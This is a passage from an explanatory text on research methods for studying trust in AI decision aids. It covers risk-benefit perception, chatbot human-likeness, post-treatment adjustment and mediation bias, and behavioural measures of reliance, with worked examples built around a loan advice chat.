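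Texts about low benefits were predicted to raise risk ratings, but the ratings fell by 0.14 points. The original experiment had shown a similar exception for nuclear power and food preservatives. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about low benefits may not produce much feeling. Alternatively, people may know that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous, which would mean they partly recognise that risk and benefit are positively related in the world.

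The replication is strong evidence that information about risk can change judgements of benefit. It does not show that feeling causes the change, because neither team measured how the texts made people feel about the technologies. Efendic and colleagues point out that a more deliberate process is still plausible, and that people may read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

The inverse relation may also result from reasonable inference. Few students know how much electricity nuclear plants supply or how reliably they run. A student who learns that inspectors have kept the plants safe might infer that competent people manage them and that the plants therefore produce power dependably. She would then have a reason to raise her benefit rating, whether or not she had come to like nuclear power.

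Perceived risk and benefit are negatively correlated even when different people rate each one. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) tested whether the correlation arises because people who rate both contrast the two or try to keep their answers consistent. They studied 575 Swedish adults and 64 everyday activities. One group rated only risk, another only benefit, and a third both. The correlation between the average ratings was −0.86 when they came from separate groups and −0.85 when they came from the same people, so a wish to be consistent cannot explain the correlation.

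However, people in separate groups may share knowledge as well as feelings. In a second study with the same list, students rated cocaine, smoking and shoplifting among the riskiest and least beneficial activities, and reading and drinking water among the safest and most beneficial. Most people could defend those ratings with evidence. A list like this may therefore produce a negative correlation because the riskier activities on it really do tend to be less beneficial.

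The second study also gives some evidence that quick intuition plays a role. Its 41 participants took a three-question test of how well they resist tempting wrong answers. Those who did better tended to have a weaker inverse relation between their own risk and benefit ratings (a correlation of 0.44, or 0.32 after adjusting for general intelligence). This result needs repeating because the sample was so small.

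The strength of the relation also depends on what the researcher correlates:

| Study | What the correlation compares | Correlation between risk and benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Finucane and colleagues, time pressure | Average ratings of 23 items | −0.80 |
| Finucane and colleagues, no time pressure | Average ratings of 23 items | −0.75 |
| Skagerlund and colleagues, separate groups | Average ratings of 64 activities | −0.86 |
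| Finucane and colleagues, time pressure | Different people's ratings of the same item | −0.37 (average) |
| Finucane and colleagues, no time pressure | Different people's ratings of the same item | −0.12 (average) |

Correlations between averages are much stronger because averaging cancels out differences between individuals. A study of one decision aid compares different people's ratings of the same thing, so the weaker correlations better predict what it will find. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a survey about unlawful file sharing, found similarly weak correlations of −0.15 for music and −0.20 for electronic books.

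### One cause behind three ratings

With a decision aid, people have an especially good reason to link risk and benefit. The amount of electricity that a nuclear plant produces has little to do with the harm an accident would cause. But the benefit and the risk of following an aid's advice both depend on how often the advice is right. Let *p* be the borrower's estimate of that share, *G* the amount she saves by following a good recommendation and *L* the amount she loses by following a bad one. Then:

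expected benefit = *p* × *G*

expected harm = (1 − *p*) × *L*

Suppose a good recommendation saves her £500 and a bad one costs her £1,000. If she thinks the aid is right 70 per cent of the time, the expected benefit is £350 and the expected harm is £300. If the chat persuades her that it is right 80 per cent of the time, the benefit rises to £400 and the harm falls to £200. She should also trust the aid more, so this one change of belief alters her ratings of trust, risk and benefit without her relying on her feelings.

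The trust, risk and benefit ratings are not independent evidence, whether the chat changed a participant's belief about the decision aid or only pleased her. If the chat group happened to include more people who are easily pleased, all three results would be misleading.

Questions about specific risks can help to separate liking from a belief about accuracy:

| Borrower's rating | If she likes the chat more | If she thinks its advice is more accurate |
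|---|---|---|
| Trust | Rises | Rises |
| Benefit of following the advice | Rises | Rises |
| Risk of following the advice | Falls | Falls |
| Risk that her data will leak | Falls | Stays the same |

If borrowers trusted the chat more and saw more benefit in it, but also saw a greater risk to their privacy, they would probably be judging its features separately rather than relying on a single good impression. A single impression would also be a less likely explanation if the chat raised trust in good recommendations and lowered trust in bad ones.

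Another test is to change the size of the loan. A borrower with a larger loan has more to gain from good advice and more to lose from bad advice. If she reasons about the consequences, she should rate both the benefit and the risk of following the advice higher. The affect heuristic does not predict this, since a feeling that raises one rating should lower the other.

Trust and perceived risk sometimes do not move together, as in the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues on automated cars and chatbots. But risk ratings there may have depended more on the obvious danger of driving than on screen design.

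### A financial chatbot with a human face

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied whether a human-like chatbot makes financial advice seem less risky. The 1,256 participants, most of them American, asked the chatbot, a simulated AI adviser, how to invest their savings and received a recommendation. The researchers varied the chatbot's avatar (a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer), name ("David" or a code such as "bot#156") and style (friendly or machine-like). They randomly assigned each participant one of the eight combinations.

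Participants then rated how human-like the chatbot seemed and completed separate scales for cognitive trust (competence and credibility) and affective trust (warmth and goodwill). A single question measured perceived risk, which Reani and colleagues describe both as the risk of the recommended investment and as the risk of following the AI's recommendation. These are different judgements, because someone can think shares are risky and still think the chatbot has chosen sensibly among them.

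According to the abstract, anthropomorphism, or human-likeness, indirectly reduced perceived risk by increasing both kinds of trust. However, the experiment does not show that giving a chatbot a face and a friendly manner makes its advice seem safer.

The design had only a small effect on how human-like the chatbot seemed. The most human-like version scored 0.57 points higher than the most machine-like one on a seven-point scale. Of the three features, conversational style had the largest effect. None of the features, alone or in combination, significantly affected either kind of trust. Reani and colleagues do not report whether the design changed the risk ratings.

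Their conclusion instead comes from correlations between participants' ratings. Perceived human-likeness correlated at 0.39 with cognitive trust and 0.59 with affective trust. Perceived risk correlated at only −0.12 with cognitive trust and 0.08 with affective trust. People who found the chatbot more human-like also tended to see slightly more risk, with a correlation of 0.10.

Reani and colleagues could still find a path from perceived human-likeness through cognitive trust to lower perceived risk, even though human-likeness went with higher perceived risk overall. In their regressions, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.218 more points of cognitive trust. Among people who found the chatbot equally human-like, each extra point of cognitive trust went with 0.320 fewer points of perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of −0.070. But among people with equal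 cognitive trust, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.154 more points of perceived risk, so the total association was 0.154 − 0.070 = 0.084. Affective trust does not support the abstract's claim either, because its association with perceived risk was slightly positive in the regression and not significant in a second type of model.

The path through trust is not an effect of the design either. The researchers randomly assigned the avatar, name and style, but not how human-like each person found the result. The design accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the variation in perceived human-likeness, so nearly all of it was among people who had used the same version. One person may like chatbots and rate David as both human-like and competent, while another gives the same chatbot low ratings for both. Comparing them reveals something about their attitudes, but it does not show how replacing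 the photograph would change the ratings.

Trust could also influence perceived human-likeness, since a person who is impressed by the advice may find the adviser more like a human expert. Reani and colleagues acknowledge that the associations in their analysis do not establish a causal order. They suggest that researchers may need to change trust in an experiment or follow people over time to establish one.

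Even if every step in the path were causal, the design would barely change perceived risk. Moving from the most machine-like version to the most human-like one would change perceived risk through cognitive trust by 0.57 × −0.070, or about −0.04 points on a seven-point scale. Cognitive trust itself would rise by about 0.12 points, or 0.14 standard deviations. With about 157 people using each version, a comparison of the two had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise that small. The lack of a significant effect on trust therefore rules out a large effect, but the design could still have an effect of this size.

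The study is also modest evidence against the idea that one feeling determines ratings of both trust and risk. If it did, people who found the chatbot warmer should have seen less risk, but ratings of warmth and risk were almost unrelated. This may be partly because some participants answered the risk question about investing in general, which has little to do with a chatbot's manner. Participants who said they knew more about finance did give somewhat higher risk ratings (a correlation of 0.17).

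Response habits may also have hidden a negative relation between trust and perceived risk, because a tendency to choose high numbers raises the correlation between them. If this habit added 0.10 to each correlation, correcting for it with a marker variable would change the correlation with perceived risk from −0.12 to −0.24 for cognitive trust, and from 0.08 to −0.02 for affective trust. Affective trust would still have almost no relation to perceived risk.

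### A survey of ChatGPT users

Choudhury and Shamszare (2024), in *The Impact of Performance Expectancy, Workload, Risk, and Satisfaction on Trust*, asked more broadly what is associated with trust in a chatbot. In February and March 2023, they surveyed 607 American adults who used ChatGPT at least once a month. Respondents rated statements about trust, workload, satisfaction and "performance expectancy", meaning perceived benefits such as working more efficiently. They also rated the statement "The benefits of using ChatGPT outweigh any potential risks".

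When one statement combines risk and benefit, researchers cannot tell whether the two move together. A person may agree with it because she sees large benefits, small risks, or both. Someone who considers ChatGPT very useful and quite dangerous could give the same answer as someone who considers it slightly useful and harmless.

Choudhury and Shamszare estimated how strongly each rating was associated with trust when the others were held constant. The standardised coefficients were 0.60 for performance expectancy, 0.17 for satisfaction, 0.11 for the risk-benefit statement and a non-significant −0.05 for workload. Risk and benefit may matter more for trust than the 0.11 suggests, because performance expectancy already covers much of the perceived benefit. The trust scale also partly measures perceived risk, since it includes statements that ChatGPT will not cause harm and that it protects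 private information.

The researchers conclude that designers can increase satisfaction, and thereby trust, by making AI applications less work to use. This indirect effect on trust appears weak in their data. The coefficients were −0.142 from workload to satisfaction and 0.165 from satisfaction to trust, giving a product of −0.023. An increase of one standard deviation in workload would thus go with a fall of about 0.02 standard deviations in trust through satisfaction.

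In the ChatGPT survey, respondents' tendency to agree with statements may have hidden a stronger relation between workload and trust. On a four-point scale, they agreed about as much that using ChatGPT was mentally demanding (3.21) as that they were satisfied with it (3.24), although they tended to disagree that they had to work hard to use it (2.20). In the convoy study, workload was more clearly associated with trust in the automated map (standardised coefficient −0.25), but the workload questionnaire had poor internal consistency. Neither study varied the interface, so neither can show that an easier interface increases trust.

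## Confounder, mediator or part of the treatment

Researchers who do vary the interface, by randomly assigning people to one of two designs, often reason like this:

1. Participants trusted design B more than design A.
2. B differs from A in feature X.
3. Therefore, X raises trust.

Let A be the loan table, B the loan chat and X conversation. If a researcher randomly assigned borrowers to the versions and kept items about ease of use out of the trust questionnaire, the first premise is sound, unless the difference in trust arose by chance. The problem is the second premise, because the conclusion requires conversation to be the only difference between the versions. If the chat also loads faster and has larger type, the researcher has tested a compound treatment, meaning a condition that changes several things at once. Suppose faster loading raises trust by 0.3 points and conversation raises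 it by 0.1. The researcher finds a difference of 0.4 points and attributes all of it to conversation.

The chat may instead be easier to use because of the conversation itself, since asking a question can be quicker than searching a table. In that case, conversation does raise trust, by making the aid easier to use. The researcher would be wrong only if they also claimed that conversation makes the advice more believable, or that a chat no easier to use than the table would have the same effect.

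### When one change alters several beliefs

A designer who changes one thing on the screen may change several of the user's beliefs. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this problem in experiments that vary one detail of an invented scenario. They call two versions "information equivalent" if both lead people to the same beliefs about the scenario's background.

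Their main experiment asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support using force against a country about to build a nuclear bomb. Some participants read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers also asked participants what they thought the country had been like ten years earlier, including its wealth and alliances. With the simplest scenario, the two groups' answers differed significantly on all ten of these background questions. Those who read about a democracy were more likely to think that the country had been rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. If they were less willing to attack it, the ally status they assumed could be the reason.

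Borrowers draw the same kind of conclusion when they take a chat window as a sign of better calculations. A researcher can check for this by asking borrowers about something that is the same in both versions, such as how many lenders the aid compares. Dafoe and colleagues call such checks placebo tests. If chat users think the aid compares more lenders, this belief may account for some of their extra trust.

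Dafoe and colleagues also tried three ways to prevent the problem. Asking participants to think about the scenario in the abstract did little. Stating facts about the country's trade and alliances helped with those facts and closely related ones, but not with others. Giving an accidental reason for the difference worked best. In this scenario, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, who either survived or died, and a military dictatorship followed if the president died. A gunman's aim has nothing to do with a country's wealth or religion, so participants had less reason to infer either.

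A researcher could similarly tell borrowers that both versions run the same calculation, or that a lottery decides which version each borrower gets. Lotteries don't fully solve the problem, though. In another experiment, Dafoe and colleagues described a firm that allocated free childcare places by lottery, and winners and losers still formed somewhat different impressions of the firm, perhaps because winners assumed that it offered more places.

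A bank that wants to know how customers will respond to the chat should not try to remove these inferences, because its customers will make them too. The inferences are a problem for a researcher who wants to measure the effect of conversation alone.

### Why usability does not confound a random assignment

In the strict sense, a confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. If borrowers chose between the chat and the table themselves, a liking for technology could be a confounder. Borrowers who like technology might be more likely to pick the chat and to trust any aid, so the chat would get higher trust ratings even if the version had no effect on trust.

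In a randomised experiment, a random number decides who uses the chat. Nothing about a borrower influences that number, least of all a usability rating that she gives twenty minutes later. Usability measured after use therefore cannot confound the effect of the version on trust, however strongly it correlates with both. It can be connected to them in other ways:

| Role of usability | Chain of cause and effect | What holding usability fixed would reveal |
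|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Conversation → usability → trust | What conversation does apart from making the aid easier |
| Part of a compound treatment | Faster loading → usability → trust, alongside conversation → trust | What conversation does without the faster loading |
| Result of trust | Version → trust → usability rating | Nothing useful, because it removes part of the effect on trust |
| Result of good advice | Better advice → trust, and better advice → usability rating | Nothing useful, because it removes part of the effect of the advice |

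A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Usability ratings can result from trust if borrowers who trust the aid stop checking its figures. They can also result from good advice, as in the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues. Several of these effects can occur in the same study.

A bank choosing which version to launch needs to know how the whole design affects trust. In every row of the table, the simple difference between the two groups' average ratings estimates that effect. A researcher who wants to advise other designers about conversation needs to know how conversation affects trust with usability held fixed, which is much harder to estimate.

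Confusing these questions leads to what *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) calls "overadjustment bias", which is controlling for a variable on the causal path from exposure to outcome. If the chat raises trust by being easier to use, a researcher who adjusts for usability removes the effect the bank wanted to know about.

### How adjustment can create a false effect

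Researchers who worry about usability often add the usability rating as a covariate when they regress trust on the version. The regression then compares the trust of chat users and table users who gave the same usability rating. This can make the version appear to affect trust when it doesn't, even though the comparison seems to hold usability fixed.

Suppose the chat raises usability ratings by 0.5 points and has no effect on trust. Borrowers also differ in how much they like technology, which the researcher did not measure. Each extra unit of liking raises both ratings by 0.6 points:

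usability = 0.5 × chat + 0.6 × liking + other influences

trust = 0.6 × liking + other influences

Here "chat" is 1 for people who used the chat and 0 for people who used the table. Liking has a variance of 1, usability ratings have a variance of 1 within each version, and the other influences are unrelated to everything else.

The researcher gets the right answer without adjustment, because random assignment gives both groups the same average liking for technology and therefore the same average trust, apart from chance differences.

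With adjustment, the answer is wrong. Within each version, usability and trust rise together because liking raises both, and their covariance is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The regression divides this by the variance of usability, which is 1, and gives usability a coefficient of 0.36. At that rate, the chat's extra 0.5 points of usability should come with 0.18 points of extra trust. Chat users show no extra trust, so the chat appears to have lowered it:

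adjusted effect of the chat = 0 − (0.36 × 0.5) = −0.18

Suppose a chat user and a table user both rated usability at 5. The table is harder to use, so something else must have raised the table user's rating, and part of that is usually a greater liking for technology. Comparing borrowers with equal usability ratings therefore undoes the balance that random assignment created. Among these borrowers, table users like technology more by 0.30 units on average, which raises their trust by 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 points.

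Collecting more data does not help. If trust ratings also have a variance of 1 within each version, the false effect will usually be statistically significant with 800 participants but not with 200.

Now suppose that liking for technology plays no part, and that each extra point of usability raises trust by 0.4 points. The chat still raises usability by 0.5, so its total effect on trust is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The regression correctly gives usability a coefficient of 0.4, and the adjusted effect of the chat is 0.20 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0. This is the correct effect of the chat apart from its being easier to use, but it would mislead a bank that wanted to know whether the chat raises trust.

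Adjusting for usability also misleads when trust affects usability ratings. Suppose the chat raises trust by 0.3 points for reasons unrelated to ease, and each point of trust raises the usability rating by 0.5 points. The chat then raises the usability rating by 0.15 points. If both ratings have a variance of 1 within each version, the slope of trust on usability is also 0.5, so the adjusted effect is 0.3 − (0.5 × 0.15) = 0.225. The researcher would conclude that usability explains a quarter of the chat's effect on trust, although it explains none of it.

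A researcher cannot tell from the ratings alone which of these situations applies. The adjusted effect of −0.18 was false because it came from an unmeasured liking for technology. It would be correct if liking played no part, each point of usability raised trust by 0.36, and the chat also lowered trust by 0.18 because it hid the figures. The averages, variances and correlations would be exactly the same in both cases.

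### The same problem in a real experiment

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, use data on opinions of a judge to demonstrate the problem. They showed 1,234 people, most of them Democrats, a short biography of Allison Eid, then a Colorado Supreme Court justice. For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants then rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to vote to keep her in her post.

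The added sentence lowered support by 0.214 points. A reviewer might suggest that it did so by making Eid seem more conservative, and ask the researchers to adjust for how far each participant's politics were from hers. Participants had placed themselves on a seven-point ideological scale before reading the biography, but they placed Eid after reading it. With this adjustment, the estimated effect shrank to −0.057 and was no longer significant.

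It doesn't follow that ideology explained most of the effect, because the sentence changed which people felt politically close to Eid. When Montgomery and colleagues split the sample, the sentence appeared to raise support by 0.257 points among people who saw her as politically close to them and to lower it by 0.460 among the rest. But the sentence had moved her perceived position about one point to the right, so people who still felt close to her after reading it were more conservative (averaging 4.6 on the scale) than people who felt close to her without reading it (3.7). The apparent gain in support came from comparing conservatives with moderates.

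A study of decision aids would have the same problem if the researcher analysed only the participants who found their version easy to use. Dropping people who fail an attention check after the session is also risky, because the people who stop paying attention to a dull table may differ from those who stop paying attention to a lively chat. Montgomery and colleagues found such practices to be common even among specialists. Of 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals, 35 adjusted for or selected participants on a variable that the treatment could have affected. In nine of these, the article's own analysis showed that it had.

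Some researchers first test whether usability differs between the versions and adjust for usability if the difference is not significant. Montgomery and colleagues explain that this test does not make the adjustment safe, because a non-significant difference may still be real. Even if average usability is equal, the chat may be easier than the table for beginners and harder for experts, so a given usability rating would still come from different kinds of people in each group.

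### What it takes to hold usability fixed

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, set out when researchers can divide an effect into a part that passes through a mediator and a part that does not. Suppose a borrower would rate her trust at 4.0 after using the table and 5.0 after using the chat, so the total effect of the chat on her trust is 1.0. If the chat were only as easy for her to use as the table, she would rate her trust at 4.4. The effect mediated by usability is then 5.0 − 4.4 = 0.6, and the direct effect is 4.4 − 4.0 = 0.4.

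Nobody can observe the rating of 4.4, so researchers estimate average effects. They usually multiply the version's effect on usability by the coefficient of usability in a regression that also includes the version. This product is the estimated mediated effect, and the version's own coefficient is the estimated direct effect. The total effect can be zero even if neither part is, for example if a chat raises trust by 0.2 points because it is easy to use and lowers it by 0.2 because it hides the figures.

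These estimates are correct only if an assumption called "sequential ignorability" holds. It requires the version to be as good as random, which the experimenter can guarantee. It also requires usability to be as good as random among people who used the same version and have the same measured traits, so those who found the chat easy must not differ from those who found it hard in any other way that affects trust. Random assignment to versions does not ensure this second condition. An unmeasured liking for technology would violate it if it affected both how easy people found the chat and how much they trusted the aid.

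A factor that differs between versions of the aid because of their design can also confound the relationship between perceived ease and trust if it affects both ratings. If the chat version explains interest rates better, borrowers may find it easier to use and have better grounds for trusting it. Adding a measure of their understanding to the regression does not generally solve the problem, because the version affects understanding. Researchers would then need further assumptions to separate the mediated effect from the direct one.

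Imai and colleagues show that data cannot test the assumption about the mediator, even in a randomised experiment, and offer a sensitivity analysis instead. The researcher supposes that unmeasured traits create a correlation, ρ, between the unexplained parts of the usability and trust ratings, and recalculates the effects for different values of ρ. The assumption implies that ρ is zero. For the example in which liking for technology raises both ratings, and with a variance of 1 for trust, their formula gives:

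| Supposed value of ρ | Mediated effect of the chat | Direct effect of the chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

The true value in the example is 0.36, but a researcher with real data would not know that. Response habits alone could produce a ρ of 0.20, enough to remove more than half of the estimated mediated effect.

Some mediation results are robust under this analysis. Imai and colleagues applied it to an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of either free speech or public order. The public-order report lowered tolerance of the Klan by an estimated 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, although this total effect was not statistically significant. Greater concern for public order accounted for an estimated 0.51 of those points. ρ would have to be −0.68 for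 this mediated effect to be zero. Imai and colleagues worried most about unmeasured conservatism, which might raise both concern for order and tolerance of the Klan. In that case, ρ would be positive and the true mediated effect would be larger than the estimate.

Studies of usability and trust are more vulnerable to unmeasured influences. The most likely ones, such as liking for technology and response habits, raise both ratings. They therefore make ρ positive, and a positive ρ could account for the whole estimated link.

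The analysis also assumes that the mediator comes before the outcome. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that another psychologist might expect opinions of the rally to change general attitudes, rather than the reverse. The order is similarly uncertain when borrowers rate usability and trust within minutes of each other. Asking about usability first does not settle the order, because borrowers may have formed their trust while using the aid.

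### The case for adjusting

The best argument for adjusting for usability is that the total effect on trust, 0.20 points, shows little about whether conversation matters apart from ease of use. Adjustment answers that question correctly if nothing unmeasured affects both the trust and usability ratings, trust does not affect perceived usability, and the usability scale is accurate.

An adjusted result can be informative even when those conditions fail. Influences that raise both the usability and trust ratings inflate the usability coefficient, so the regression subtracts too much from the effect of a version that is easier to use. If the chat still has a clear trust advantage after this adjustment, ease of use is probably not the whole explanation. If the advantage disappears, the researcher cannot tell whether usability explained it or the adjustment removed a real effect.

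This reasoning has exceptions. Random error in the usability ratings makes the regression subtract too little. In the example where usability accounts for the whole effect of 0.20, suppose only 70 per cent of the variance in usability ratings within each version is real. The coefficient of usability falls from 0.4 to 0.28, and a false direct effect of 0.20 − (0.28 × 0.5) = 0.06 remains. An unmeasured trait can also push usability and trust ratings in opposite directions. For example, experienced borrowers might find any interface easy but be suspicious of all automated advice, which would make an easier version seem to have a positive direct effect when it has none.

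In *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, the statistician Paul Rosenbaum (1984) gave a more limited defence of adjusting for variables that a treatment has affected. He argued that it may be advisable in observational studies, where researchers do not assign the treatment, if the variable can stand in for an important trait that nobody measured beforehand. For example, test scores from the second year of high school might stand in for scores before high school. He said it may also be advisable if the groups differ greatly on a variable that the treatment was unlikely to affect much. In both cases, he advised checking how much the conclusion depends on assumptions about the treatment's effect on that variable.

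This defence could apply if a bank let customers choose their version of the aid and had no earlier data on them. The number of banking apps they later reported using might stand in for their earlier comfort with technology. A usability rating of the aid would be a poor substitute, because the version is likely to affect it. A randomised experiment also has less need for a substitute, since the groups already have the same traits on average.

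Researchers can estimate how usability affects trust without relying on the correlation between the two ratings. If the version affects trust *only* through usability, they can divide its effect on trust by its effect on usability. This gives the correct answer in both examples, 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.4 where usability raises trust and 0 / 0.5 = 0 where liking for technology raises both ratings. But this condition, which statisticians call an exclusion restriction, rarely holds when a design changes more than ease of use. If the chat's explanations raised trust by another 0.3 points, the calculation would give 0.50 / 0.5 = 1.0 instead of 0.4.

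Another approach is to control the mediator during the experiment. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose giving some participants information about a possible mediator and withholding it from others. These designs need weaker assumptions than earlier methods and can identify the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the treatment when the mediator is set to the same value for everyone. For example, a researcher could tell some borrowers that the aid is right in 80 per cent of cases. If the chat raised trust less among those borrowers, beliefs about accuracy would probably explain part of the chat's effect. Information cannot make an awkward screen easier to use, however, so to hold usability fixed, researchers would have to build versions that vary ease of use and the feature of interest separately.

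### Traits measured before use

Researchers can safely adjust for ratings that participants give before they use either version, because the version cannot have affected them and random assignment balances them on average. If the researcher in the example had measured liking for technology beforehand and added it to the regression instead of usability, the estimated effect of the chat would correctly have been zero. Liking accounts for 36 per cent of the variance in trust in that example, so adjusting for it would also have improved precision about as much as having 1 / 0.64 = 1.56 times as many participants.

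The gain could be larger in practice. In the study by He and colleagues, the general tendency to trust automation had a correlation of 0.77 with trust. If a measure taken before use correlated as strongly with trust, adjusting for it would leave 1 − 0.77² = 41 per cent of the variance in trust unexplained.

Measuring traits beforehand also makes it more reasonable, though still not safe, to add usability to the regression afterwards. With both liking and usability in the regression, the example's false effect disappears. But if the questionnaire captured only half the variance in liking, the false effect would shrink from −0.18 to about −0.11 instead of disappearing. Any trait the researcher had not thought of would still cause bias.

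Early questions can change how people respond to what follows. Borrowers who have just answered ten questions about trusting machines may view the aid more suspiciously. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse the trade-off between influencing participants with early questions and measuring traits too late. Where possible, researchers can ask the questions in a separate session some days earlier, which should weaken any influence on the ratings. If they assign versions only when people return, those who drop out in between cannot bias the comparison, although the remaining sample may be less typical of the bank's customers.

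## What behaviour shows that ratings do not

A randomised comparison can show that people trust the loan chat more than the table, but the researcher must also record people's decisions to find out whether they follow the chat's advice more often and whether they follow it when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that used people's decisions to measure appropriate reliance on AI advice. It excludes experiments that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind.

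### Four measures from ten decisions

Suppose a loan officer estimates the chance that each of ten applicants will repay a loan. For each one, she then sees the aid's estimate and gives a final estimate. Both she and the aid favour lending when their estimate is above 50 per cent. The applicants are past customers, so the researcher knows who repaid.

| Applicant | Officer's first estimate | Aid's estimate | Officer's final estimate | Repaid? | Aid's advice |
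|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 80 | 75 | Yes | Right |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 60 | Yes | Right |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 60 | Yes | Right |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 40 | No | Right |
| 5 | 20 | 60 | 30 | Yes | Right |
| 6 | 30 | 10 | 20 | No | Right |
| 7 | 70 | 30 | 40 | Yes | Wrong |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | 70 | Yes | Wrong |
| 9 | 60 | 80 | 70 | No | Wrong |
| 10 | 40 | 90 | 40 | No | Wrong |

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the aid's advice. Here it is 7 out of 10, since the officer went against the aid only for applicants 5, 8 and 10. But she had already reached the aid's conclusion on her own for applicants 1, 6 and 9. With only two options, an officer who ignored the aid and tossed a coin would still agree with it about half the time.

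The switch rate leaves out those coincidences. The officer and the aid first disagreed about seven applicants, and she changed her decision for four of them, a rate of 57 per cent.

Weight of advice measures how far she moved towards the aid's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (aid's estimate − first estimate)

For applicant 2, it is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the aid, and 1 means she adopted its estimate. Her average over the ten applicants is 0.45. Unlike the switch rate, this measure captures her change on applicant 5, whose estimate she raised from 20 to 30 while still refusing the loan. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the aid's, and it becomes erratic when the two are very close.

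None of these three measures shows whether the officer followed the aid in the right cases, so the researcher also needs to count separately how often she accepted right and wrong advice. She accepted five of the six right recommendations and two of the four wrong ones. She made seven correct decisions after seeing the advice, more than the five she made before seeing it or the six the aid got right alone.

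The choice between agreement rate and switch rate matters less for ranking people than for interpreting their scores. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment on university students, the two rates correlated at 0.70, and reported trust had an equally weak relationship with each. But participants agreed with the aid 73 per cent of the time and switched to its answer in only 35 per cent of disagreements. Someone who saw only the agreement rate might greatly overestimate how often they deferred to the aid.

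### Readiness to accept and ability to judge

A new interface can make people accept more right advice simply by making them accept more advice of every kind. Signal detection theory separates this general readiness from the ability to tell good advice from bad. Let *H* be the share of right advice that a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Then:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

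c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") is a person's ability to judge advice, and it is zero if she accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The criterion, c, measures her readiness to accept it, and is negative if she leans towards accepting.

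For the loan officer, *H* is 0.83 and *F* is 0.50, which gives a d′ of 0.97 and a c of −0.48. She can tell correct advice from incorrect advice to some extent, and she leans towards accepting it. Ten decisions are far too few for a precise estimate. Small samples often produce an *H* of 1 or an *F* of 0, for which z is infinite, so analysts commonly add half a case to each count.

Here are three invented versions of the loan aid, each of which gives right advice in 80 per cent of cases:

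| Version | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
| Friendly chat | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 | 78% |
| Chat that shows its figures | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0 | 85% |

A rise in accuracy does not prove that an interface helps people to think. The friendly chat raises the share of correct decisions by eight percentage points, although its users are no better at judging advice. They gain because they accept more advice, right or wrong, and the aid is usually right. If the aid were right only half the time, the same chat would lower the share of correct decisions from 70 to about 68 per cent.

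Trust ratings can predict better decisions when an aid is usually right, because accepting more of its answers then improves accuracy. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 people to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same face, first alone and then with a simulated algorithm that was right 95 per cent of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82 to 91 per cent, and people who had said beforehand that they trusted the algorithm improved more than those who had not. But accepting every answer would have raised average accuracy to 95 per cent, so the result doesn't show that trusting people were good at spotting the algorithm's mistakes.

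### When people prefer the less helpful design

Two older experiments on nutrition advice show how ratings can lead designers to choose the wrong version. In the first, participants judged whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*). A simulated AI gave them advice that was right three-quarters of the time. The 65 people who received explanations saw ones that listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised in one half of the session, and ones that showed four plates it classed as similar in the other half.

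| | Ingredient list | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Participants trusted the AI more with the ingredient list, and 63 per cent preferred the list, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates. Each question had only two answers, so a person who answered wrongly after wrong advice had accepted it. The averages therefore imply that people with the list were worse at telling right advice from wrong (d′ of about 0.8, compared with 1.1 for the plates) and readier to accept advice (c of −0.46, compared with −0.22).

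The trust ratings sometimes matched performance. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw none (3.56 compared with 3.17), and they also made more correct decisions (74 per cent compared with 68). But which explanation people trusted more depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and they trusted the similar plates more. A designer who tested trust with that exercise would have chosen one explanation, and a designer who tested it with real decisions would have chosen the other.

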